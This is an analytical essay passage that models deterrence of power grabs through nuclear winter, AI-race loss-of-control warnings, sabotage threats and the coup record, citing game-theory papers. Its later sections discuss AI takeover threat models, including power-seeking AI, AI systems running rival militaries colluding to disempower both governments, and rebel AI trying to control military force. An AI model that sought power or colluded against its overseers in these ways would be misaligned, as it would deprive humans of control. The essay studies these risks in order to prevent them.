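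Sagan, already famous from television, took the idea to the public in the Sunday magazine *Parade* and to policymakers in *Foreign Affairs*. There he argued that a large first strike could be suicidal even if nobody retaliated. He wanted both superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter.

In the two-faction game, retaliation affects M, the payoff when both sides attack. Nuclear winter also lowers S, the payoff from attacking alone. Suppose a government values a climate disaster at −30 and thinks its strike has a 10% chance of causing one. With q at 0.6, S falls from 7 to 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 30 = 3.3. The lower payoff discourages ambitious governments as well as frightened ones, because it makes victory less attractive.

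If nuclear winter begins only above a certain number of explosions, however, a government could attack with slightly fewer. Its victim would then have to choose between giving in and retaliating, which would ruin both countries. That is a game of Chicken, which favours whoever moves first. Nuclear winter therefore deters a first strike only if the attacker needs a strike large enough to risk causing a nuclear winter.

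### How critics revised the estimates

Government scientists at first broadly agreed with the warning. In August 1983 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the study in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The Livermore scientists thought smoke could cut the light reaching the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. They also admitted a serious weakness in the study. They had no way to calculate how fast the smoke would leave the atmosphere, so they assumed the normal rate, which they knew was wrong.

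Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, wanted to refute the theory and criticised it in *Nature*, but conceded that nobody had ruled it out. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. The dispute has continued. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) recounts that researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory concluded in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not cool the whole planet. Other scientists then found that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 had risen as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. A 2022 study estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people.

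In a 2025 report for Congress, the US National Academies split the path from explosions to social collapse into six stages, beginning with the choice of weapons and targets. An error at any stage carries through to the later ones. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as still divided.

A leader considering a first strike would need to be confident that the sceptics are right, so the message can work even if scientists disagree. But the people delivering it have to be honest about the doubt. If Sagan's supporters had presented the worst estimate as certain, the milder results of 1986 could have made the whole danger look invented.

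### What the record shows about Reagan and Gorbachev

President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. Both statements are consistent with a belief in nuclear winter, but neither mentions the climate. Reagan had also used the first one in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the *Science* paper.

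Even without nuclear winter, blast, fire and radiation were enough to make victory look worthless to Reagan. In February 1982 the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared a briefing for him that predicted up to 80 million American losses after a Soviet attack, as History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports.

American officials studied nuclear winter. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a February 1984 briefing in which the Defense Nuclear Agency warned of "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 study in which several agencies projected severe disruption of food production. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". There is less sign that any of this changed what the government did. In detailed attack planning, American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust a target would produce, according to a 1985 report that the Los Angeles Times covered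 in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger responded that the science only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already American policy. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, complains that the National Academies opened their 2025 report with the same sentence. NTI (2023), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, found that countries' nuclear policies still did not reflect the global effects of a nuclear war.

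Evidence about the Soviet side is thinner. US intelligence agencies wrote in a secret December 1984 assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, that they knew what Soviet leaders said about the subject in public but not what they privately believed. A government that hopes to weaken its rival's resolve can publicise a shared danger without believing in it, so its public statements are weak evidence that it feels restrained.

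The best-known evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev is his own recollection. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ingram says there is strong evidence that the idea affected both Reagan and Gorbachev when they met in 1985 and 1986, but cites none. Gorbachev's memory may be accurate, but he was speaking 15 years later, when nuclear winter was an attractive explanation because it let people credit scientists and reason.

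Officials who worked for Reagan remember a different cause. In November 1983, Soviet leaders apparently feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, several officials, including the national security adviser Robert McFarlane, said that learning of this fear helped turn Reagan towards diplomacy. Fritz Ermarth, a former intelligence official, replied that hindsight exaggerated the danger. If McFarlane was right, Reagan was moved by learning that his rival was frightened, rather than by the thought that victory would ruin his own country.

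The documents show that officials took nuclear winter seriously, but none records a decision that either leader made because of it. The prospect may have reinforced a conclusion Reagan had already reached. The declaration did not end nuclear threats. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine and warned other countries not to interfere.

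### A survey experiment on nuclear retaliation

Ingram, at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested whether information about nuclear winter makes people less willing to use nuclear weapons. In January 2023 he surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and about how they expected people to die in a nuclear war, then looked at two infographics for one minute. The infographics were based on the 2022 famine study and also covered scientists' disagreement about the scale of the effects.

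Everyone then read two invented news stories. In the first, Ukraine fired 40 missiles deep into Russia. In the second, Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and killed at least 15,000 people. Participants rated several responses, and the table shows how many supported a nuclear strike on Russia.

| | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
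| **United States** | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| **Britain** | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| **US Democrats only** | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| **British Conservatives only** | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |

Ingram describes the results as statistically significant. A simple comparison of the totals supports this for the two countries together (p = 0.02), but not for the United States (p = 0.08) or Britain (p = 0.15) alone. He emphasises the larger drop among supporters of the parties then in power. But in the United States, the number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30 while the national total fell by 27, so support among everyone else rose slightly, from 62 to 65. Either the information affected only Democrats or much of the difference between the parties was due to chance.

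Unlike the other group, the informed group had also estimated deaths from a nuclear war. Making those estimates may have reduced support for retaliation even without the infographics. On the other hand, both groups read a fictional expert's warning that a limited nuclear exchange would be hard to contain. That may have reduced the difference between them by giving the people without infographics a reason to fear escalation too.

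In terms of the two-faction game, the participants were choosing between joining the fight (M) and holding back (L) after their rival had already attacked. The result suggests that news of a shared disaster makes some people less willing to join a fight. It does not show that such news would stop anyone from starting one, and Ingram notes that his scenario did not cover preventing first use.

Only 9.1% of American participants and 5.4% of British participants said they already had a good understanding of nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s, and fewer said they had one from recent studies. Even a warning of shared danger that reached millions of people can evidently be forgotten within a generation.

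### Winning the AI race or losing control of it

The most influential message about advanced AI has been that whoever builds it first will dominate. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). He wanted the United States to gain a comfortable lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then negotiate rules from a position of strength.

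Similar language soon appeared in official documents. Later in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The White House called its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects further examples, such as OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that governments use this rivalry to justify dropping safety rules, although a lead in AI rarely lasts. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

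Rendall and colleagues fear that such talk could itself start a race, so they offer a competing message that a race could end with nobody in control. Developers can build powerful AI faster if they neglect alignment, the work of making a system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. A race would leave less time for that work and encourage secrecy, and the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. The winner might then have a system that nobody could correct or switch off.

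Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan relies on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without attacking. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in this. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even if the United States won the race, its monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

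Like nuclear winter, loss of control over AI would harm the winner too. Its probability is harder to estimate, because volcanoes and wildfires show how smoke behaves in the atmosphere, while nobody has observed a superintelligent system. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is a reason for serious concern, but a leader who prefers to believe the rest could easily do so.

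### When a shared danger restrains a racer

A race to build superintelligence is an attempt to seize power if the winner expects to use it to dominate. The next table applies the two-faction game to such a race, with q at 0.6. A loss of control is worth −30 to everyone, while being locked out is worth 0. Each row gives a different belief about when a loss of control might happen.

| Belief about loss of control | S | L | M | Threshold p* |
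|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot happen | 7 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| 10% chance if either side races or both do | 3.3 | −3 | −0.3 | 71% |
| 10% chance for each side that races (19% if both do) | 3.3 | −3 | −3.3 | None: holding back pays at any p |
| 10% chance if only the rival races, 5% if both do, none if only one's own side does | 7 | −3 | 1.35 | 41% |

In the second row, the danger makes racing alone less attractive, so a leader has to be more worried about the rival before racing too. It can also restrain an ambitious leader, who would otherwise race whatever the rival did. If q is 0.8, S falls from 11 to 6.9, which is less than the 10 that each side gets from mutual restraint, so this leader now races only if the rival's attempt is more than about 53% likely.

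The same danger does not deter a leader who is certain that the rival will race, because the disaster is then just as likely whether the leader races or holds back. It therefore drops out of the comparison between M and L. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect. In Tan's model of a race that is already under way, a greater shared danger does not slow anyone down and widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy AI at an expected loss. A smaller disaster during the race would not stop them either, because the winner would still take everything.

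Abraham and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model for the research organisation RAND. A country that speeds up alone is more likely to be first, but both countries then face extra danger. Suppose that speeding up raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that being first is worth 10 more than being second. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so mutual restraint is stable if the extra danger's expected harm to each country exceeds 2. But it is also stable for both to speed up, however great the harm, because a country that slows down alone gives up its chance of winning without removing the danger. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues conclude that, even when the danger outweighs the benefit of being first, the two countries need ways to confirm that they agree on this and to check what the other is doing.

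The result in the third row is different because a second racer adds to the danger. Holding back then reduces the chance of disaster even if the rival goes ahead, and with these numbers that reduction is worth slightly more than the chance of winning. To restrain someone already convinced that the rival is racing, a speaker therefore needs evidence of how much a second racer adds to the danger, and not just a warning that the disaster would be terrible.

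Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control would have to be for two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a state which races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a state which pauses to concentrate on safety has none. A pausing state may still win, so its restraint lowers the total danger a little. In their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, face two very different conditions:

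- If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once the cost of losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win.
- If the rival races, pausing is the better choice only once that cost exceeds about 8.9 times the value of a safe win.

Between these figures, each state prefers to do what the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, the figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Warnings about lock-in have the opposite effect, because they imply that the winner would take everything. If an author gives equal weight to permanent domination and loss of control, the warning about domination may therefore cancel much of the benefit of the warning about loss of control.

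Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and government actions, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Abiri notes that President Trump has since described AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. In this model, public concern matters only if it changes how heads of government weigh the danger.

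Greater danger does more to encourage restraint in a model where rivals can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose AI may outrun safety research. Among the strategies it compares, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is medium, and only restraint is stable when it is high. The leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, since the risk depends on the most advanced system. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

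Trust still matters even when both sides dislike the danger. In a related model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If both firms suspect this strongly enough, they race until disaster strikes, even if both are reasonable. Describing a rival as a fanatic who does not care about safety could therefore undo a warning about shared danger, even though it makes the danger sound greater.

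*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a race also becomes more dangerous as more firms join it, because each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt these firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This may help explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI but kept building the technology.

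This finding conflicts with Forethought's advice to keep several AI projects running as a safeguard against coups. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest two ways to slow the race without merging the existing companies. A firm that can credibly commit to safer development gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and a cautious public project may do the same.

### Leaders who trust their own safety work

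The last row of the table describes a leader who trusts the safety work of their own side but not that of the rival. This leader sees no danger in racing alone. If both sides race, the careful side may finish first, which halves the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. The threshold drops from the original 50% to 41%, so the warning makes this leader more willing to race.

A more frightening description makes things worse in this case. If loss of control is valued at −100 instead of −30, the threshold falls to 28%. But for a leader who believes the danger is the same whoever races, as in the second row, the same change raises the threshold from 71% to 84%. The same warning can therefore restrain one government and alarm another, depending on whom each blames for the danger.

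The message works only if leaders believe that the danger is real, that it would reach them too, and that they have no special ability to avoid it. The third belief may be the hardest to instil, because company executives and defence officials have strong motives to see their own people as more careful than their rivals. Evidence of failures on their own side is therefore more useful than evidence of a rival's failures. An American official who learns that an American company lost control of a model has less reason to think an American victory would be safe.

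Some leaders may accept the danger and race anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who considers a rival's permanent rule as bad as extinction will take a large risk of extinction to prevent it. Warnings about lock-in encourage this view when they describe defeat as the end of everything worth having. If a losing side might still keep some of those things, or could secure them by agreement, it would help to say so.

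Progress in alignment creates a more lasting problem. If developers learn to control superintelligence, the shared danger shrinks, but they could still gain by dominating everyone else. The situation then moves from the second row of the table back to the first, and to the low-danger case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms only race. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success would also make governments complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which people trust because it has not failed so far.

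Lock-in and loss of control also depend on opposite assumptions about alignment, since a ruler can use AI to hold power permanently only if the AI obeys. While nobody knows whether it will, an author can honestly give both warnings by saying that a race may produce either an AI nobody controls or one that serves a single faction. But a leader who is confident about alignment will dismiss the first risk and conclude that the winner can rule for ever.

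Keeping alignment research secret to preserve the fear would be reckless. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing it, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. As a precedent, they note that American officials shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But each advance in alignment makes the warning less effective, so the warning can at best buy time for protections that would still work if AI were perfectly obedient. One such protection is a guaranteed share of the benefits for the losing side. Tan finds that a large enough share would remove the pressure to deploy AI at an expected loss. Guaranteeing a share also raises L in the two-faction game.

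### Threatening to sabotage whoever gets ahead

If an AI race does not endanger its winner, rivals could try to make winning dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks on a rival's AI project and, if those failed, attack its data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

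A believable threat of sabotage would lower q. If it cut a faction's chance of success from 60% to 30%, S would fall from 7 to 1 and the threshold would rise from 50% to 75%. The threat would remain useful even after researchers had solved alignment, because it does not depend on the AI being dangerous to its owner.

It is less clear that anybody would believe it. The doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about preventive war over AI apply here too, at least until a government can see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But by then the rival might be only weeks from being able to defend itself, so both sides would have to decide quickly.

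A threat of sabotage also has to be planned and ordered, whereas smoke would cause a nuclear winter whatever the enemy intended. Each side therefore has to prepare the means, place spies or malicious software inside the other's systems, and decide how much progress by the other would trigger an attack. The rival cannot tell whether these preparations are for deterrence or for a first move, which creates a security dilemma that false alarms would worsen. A government that disabled its rival's data centres before starting its own bid for dominance might raise its q to 0.8, at which point it would do better by going ahead whatever the rival did.

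The two kinds of vulnerability therefore need different messages. "Neither of us knows how to control this" describes a problem that rivals share and could work on together. "We will destroy your data centres if you get too far ahead" gives the listener a reason to hide them, protect them and finish sooner. It could also raise p, because the speaker has said they are willing to attack first.

Between factions in one country, the threat would rarely be mutual. A president could send police or soldiers to shut down a company's data centres, while the company would have no lawful way to disable the government's. Executives who feared a raid might move their most important work abroad, where a legislature or court would find it harder to see what they were building.

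## Saying that seized power does not last: the evidence from coups

A bid for power can fail because a rival sabotages it, or because soldiers, officials or the public bring down whoever made it. A speaker who can truthfully point to the second danger can argue against seizing power without threatening anyone.

In the two-faction game, the claim that seized power does not last lowers q, a faction's estimate of the chance that it would take power and keep it. The claim also raises L, because a rival's rule wouldn't last either, so a faction that holds back can hope to recover. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and L rises from 0 to 2, the threshold rises from 50% to 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. The evidence from coups supports only part of the claim, but anyone trying to calm rivals will be tempted to overstate it because it is so useful.

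### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that standard, 227 of the 457 attempts it found (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was between 46% and 56% in every region except Europe, where four of only 12 attempts succeeded.

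Coups became rarer after the 1960s, but no less likely to succeed. Between 2003 and 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. In the year to February 2022, six succeeded and three failed, the same proportion (Inkstick Media, 2022). allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists military takeovers since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon, but leaves out Chad. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Naunihal Singh finds no evidence that these coups caused one another. He thinks several countries already prone to coups happened to have them at about the same time.

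Holding power for a week is much easier than keeping it, but a 50% success rate may still not be an upper limit on q, because the rate is an average over people who thought their chances were good enough to try. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never came into the open, so a faction picked at random would probably do worse. One reason they leave these plots out is that governments sometimes invent them to justify emergency rule, much as a president could misuse a warning about lock-in.

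The figures also come mostly from countries unlike the leading AI countries. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh explains that coups are most common in poor countries with a recent history of coups and a government neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. The United States and China don't fit that description, so an ordinary military coup in either would probably have much less than an even chance of succeeding.

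Powell and Thyne also removed 52 self-coups from their list, events in which a leader already in office seizes powers that the constitution does not grant. By nonplus's estimates, most of the risk from AI involves a head of government, so the best-known coup data are least informative about the most worrying route.

### What happens to people who seize power

Some coup leaders lose power quickly. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba took over Burkina Faso in January 2022, saying the government was failing to protect people from jihadists. Other officers overthrew him eight months later and gave much the same reason.

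General Abdourahamane Tchiani has lasted longer in neighbouring Niger. He overthrew an elected president in 2023 and has since extended military rule until at least 2030. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup researcher Salah Ben Hammou writes that the war Tchiani promised to win got worse, and that junior officers and frontline soldiers suffered for it. Some of them tried to overthrow him on 29 August 2026 but failed. A diplomatic source quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) said that the presidential guard had retaken the capital's air base with Russian help. A ruler can therefore survive a revolt by soldiers he depends on if his guard stays loyal and a foreign ally helps him.

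Researchers know less about how long coup leaders typically last than about how often coups succeed. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) observes that some leaders rule for decades and others for days, and that political scientists have paid comparatively little attention to those who came to power through coups and self-coups.

The best evidence against the claim that seized power is always fragile is *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018). It compares dictators who forcibly replaced a whole regime, through a rebellion, an uprising or a major coup, with dictators who emerged from an irregular reshuffle within the ruling elite. The first group were three to five times less likely to lose power by force. Sudduth and Bell argue that winning such a fight is better proof of strength to potential rivals than a parade, which any dictator can hold. The advantage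 fades as alliances shift, and a leader's proven strength does not deter assassins.

A new ruler can also use the early period to become harder to remove. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that a successful coup temporarily weakens other elites, which gives the new dictator an opportunity to purge them. In the past, such a ruler still had to find new supporters and keep them loyal. If AI systems were about to become good enough to replace those supporters, the ruler might need only a short period of safety.

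Leaders removed by a coup or other irregular process usually suffer exile, jail or death afterwards. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that 80% did, compared with about 8% of leaders who left office in a regular way. These figures cover all leaders, including elected ones, so they don't measure the fate of coup leaders in particular.

Quoting the 80% to discourage a plotter could make a sitting president more likely to act first. Suppose the figure convinces a general that failure is worth −10 rather than −5. With q at 0.6, S falls from 7 to 5 and the general's threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. A president who reads the same figure also learns what a rival's coup would mean for the person it removes. If that lowers the president's L from 0 to −5, the president's threshold falls to 5/(5 + 8), or 38%.

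Fear of a coup can make a ruler dangerous to other countries. Goemans argues that leaders sometimes start foreign wars to deal with threats from their own armies. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, purged his inner circle, put down a revolt by some of his best regiments and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors. Predicting that a ruler who seizes power will soon fall may therefore help discourage a seizure, but it may also make a ruler who has already seized power more dangerous.

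### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Most officers neither plan a coup nor lead the resistance to it, but they have to choose a side once it has begun. In *Seizing power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, Singh says he thinks their choice decides the outcome. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Officers don't want to be on the losing side or start a civil war, so they join the side they expect to win, even if they prefer the other one.

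Suppose an officer thinks that joining a failed coup would cost 10, in the form of prison, and that opposing a successful one would cost 5, in the form of a ruined career. Let s be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Joining has an expected cost of 10(1 − s) and staying loyal has an expected cost of 5s, so the officer joins when

s > 10 / (10 + 5) = 67%.

An officer might stay loyal if he thinks the coup has a 60% chance of success but join if he thinks it has a 70% chance. Each officer who joins makes success more likely, which gives the next one more reason to join. The same army can therefore defeat a coup or let it succeed, depending on what its officers expect of each other.

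Public statements about takeovers are partly self-fulfilling because they can change those expectations. If a respected author writes that AI has made takeovers easy, every officer's s may rise a little, and each knows that the others have read it too. s falls if officers, judges and party leaders say in advance that they would refuse to serve a government that took power illegally.

Governments already face this problem when they comment on coups abroad. American law forbids direct foreign assistance to a government whose leader was overthrown in a military coup. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into an accomplished fact, while saying nothing can signal acceptance. Someone who warns about AI-enabled coups could make the first mistake by writing as if the outcome were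 already settled.

Other countries might also discourage officers from joining a coup by promising asylum to those who refuse to take part. In the example, if this reduced the penalty for opposing a successful coup from 5 to 2.5, an officer would have to be 80% sure of success before joining.

Singh goes further and argues that public opinion has little influence. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he writes that there is no reason to think plotters hesitate when the public is against them. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach accepts the coordination theory but not this claim about public opinion. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin only in 1950. In Japan in 1936, senior officers wavered until the emperor ordered them to put down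 a revolt, and after that no one with influence could support it. In Turkey in 2016, crowds confronted the plotters' tanks and every major opposition party condemned the coup, which failed.

Orbach's cases are few, but they suggest that people outside the army who want to prevent a coup can influence what officers expect, especially if they include the plotters' natural allies. The Turkish opposition parties had strong reasons to want the president gone, so their condemnation of the coup was more informative to officers than a statement from his own party would have been.

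### Whether penalties deter coups

Until the 1970s, other governments mostly tolerated coups. In the 1980s they began to treat the overthrow of an elected leader as illegitimate, and to punish it by cutting aid or suspending the country from regional organisations. The African Union, for example, suspends members after an unconstitutional change of government.

Singh thinks this norm has probably deterred some coups. Attempts became less common, particularly where donors were more likely to cut off money. Many coup leaders once claimed openly that soldiers would govern better than politicians, but later ones denied that they had carried out a coup and promised early elections. This change suggests that they cared how others reacted.

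The evidence is only suggestive, because other things changed at the same time. The superpowers stopped sponsoring coups after the Cold War, and many countries became richer. Aid cuts, criticism and suspension also tend to come together, so we can't tell from the decline in coups how much suspension achieves alone. The African Union's rule was in place throughout the coups of the 2020s, so it doesn't stop every plotter, but nobody can count the coups it may have prevented.

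Any deterrent effect is now weakening. The United States and its allies have been reluctant to punish coups in important countries such as Egypt and Pakistan. When Burkina Faso's junta lost military cooperation with the European Union, it turned to Russia's Wagner group. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* suggests that recent successes may have taught plotters to expect no meaningful condemnation. Singh wants penalties to be almost automatic, so that governments cannot make exceptions for allies.

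In the two-faction game, penalties reduce the value of success. If they cut it from 15 to 12, with q at 0.6, S falls to 5.2 and the threshold rises from 50% to about 62%. But a rule that protects only whoever is in office would leave a president free to stage a self-coup. Singh therefore favours penalising elected leaders who make themselves dictators as well as soldiers who overthrow elected leaders, which would bring the rule closer to a symmetric safeguard.

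Penalties also work only on people who need something from those who impose them. A junta that depends on foreign loans has to care about losing them, but a faction whose AI systems had given it a decisive strategic advantage would not need such help. A norm that might deter an ordinary coup today therefore offers little protection against lock-in.

### When a ruler no longer needs helpers

All this evidence comes from rulers who depended on other people. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, lead author on Forethought's 2025 report, gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. Soldiers belong to the society they govern, and a country can't function if enough of its people stop cooperating, unless AI can do their work.

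A speaker can't consistently claim both that AI will make power permanent and that seized power never lasts, unless the claims concern different periods or levels of AI. Citing the record of coups does little to rebut a plotter who expects AI to replace soldiers, because the rulers in that record had no AI that could do so.

The most detailed case for permanence is *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things, whereas software can be copied and checked for errors. The argument covers what would be possible once such systems exist and do what their makers intend, but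 it doesn't show that anybody could reach that position without being stopped.

Cotra describes how a company might seize power if AI began to improve itself rapidly and that company pulled far ahead of its rivals. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on the company's systems for protection, because no others would be good enough. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. To prevent this, Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would check that they do both.

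In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks that taking control by force would be much harder. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its weapons are guarded, offline and operated by people. Steckler once commanded a US Army attack helicopter company and was responsible for about $400 million of equipment. He thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Today's military drones also need people to launch them. The military is slow to replace old equipment, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

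Steckler is writing about AI systems that rebel, so his points apply to some people more than others. A company executive would face most of the same obstacles. A president already commands the two million troops and would need only their obedience, or enough time to replace them. But if replacing them takes decades, a president who tried to seize power would have to rely on human soldiers, some of whom might refuse.

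He accepts that a superintelligent system might overcome any single obstacle but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. If it had a 70% chance of overcoming each of five obstacles, its chance of overcoming all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. That calculation treats the obstacles as independent, which they may not be. An AI that overcame the first few would probably be capable enough to have a better than 70% chance with each of the rest.

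Cotra and Steckler disagree mainly about how quickly AI could come to control physical force. Nobody can settle that yet, though both accounts allow for a period when AI is already powerful but rulers still need people. The table shows what the evidence supports before, during and after that period.

| What AI can do | Whom a ruler still needs | What a speaker can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| It assists people, who run the army and the economy | Soldiers, officials and workers | About half of open coup attempts fail within a week, and many successful plotters later lose power |
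| It does much of the planning and office work, but people still operate most weapons and factories | Fewer people, mainly soldiers and technicians | An attempt would be a gamble, because these people may refuse and the AI may not obey |
| It does nearly all military and economic work and reliably obeys | Almost nobody | Past coups give no reason to expect the ruler to fall |

Dividing the claims by period removes the contradiction but creates a timing problem. A faction might seize power while rulers still need human helpers and try to keep it until AI can replace those helpers. Suppose it has a 60% chance of taking power and then a 15% chance each year of losing it until that point. If that point is five years away, the chance of taking power and keeping it is 0.6 × 0.85⁵, or 27%, and the threshold is 76%. If it is two years away, the figures are 43% and 68%. If AI can already replace the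 helpers, they are 60% and 50%, as in the original game.

The argument that seized power does not last therefore gets weaker as AI improves, even if everyone accepts it. It can persuade a faction to wait, which leaves more time to adopt safeguards. But a faction that waits only because its chances are poor may act as soon as they improve.

### How much instability a warning can honestly claim

Saying that no seizure of power ever lasts might be meant only to calm rivals, but it could make a warning less credible, because heads of government and AI executives have advisers who can look up the record. About half of coups succeed at first, and Tchiani was still in power after three years and an armed revolt. Readers who learned this might doubt the rest of the message, including the parts about loss of control. They might even conclude that the author thinks a seizure would work and so needed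 to exaggerate, which would raise q.

If people believed the exaggeration, it would do a different kind of harm. A legislator who thinks anyone who seizes power soon loses it has little reason to spend time on audits or limits on military AI. Those safeguards would be missing when machines became able to replace soldiers.

One can still make the narrower claim that anyone who tried to seize power with AI in the next few years would be taking a serious risk. They would have to rely on either people, who can refuse, or AI systems, which nobody can be sure will obey. Relying more on one reduces the danger from the other without removing it. Cotra imagines an extreme case in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments. In that case, someone who had replaced disloyal generals with such systems would have gained nothing by it.

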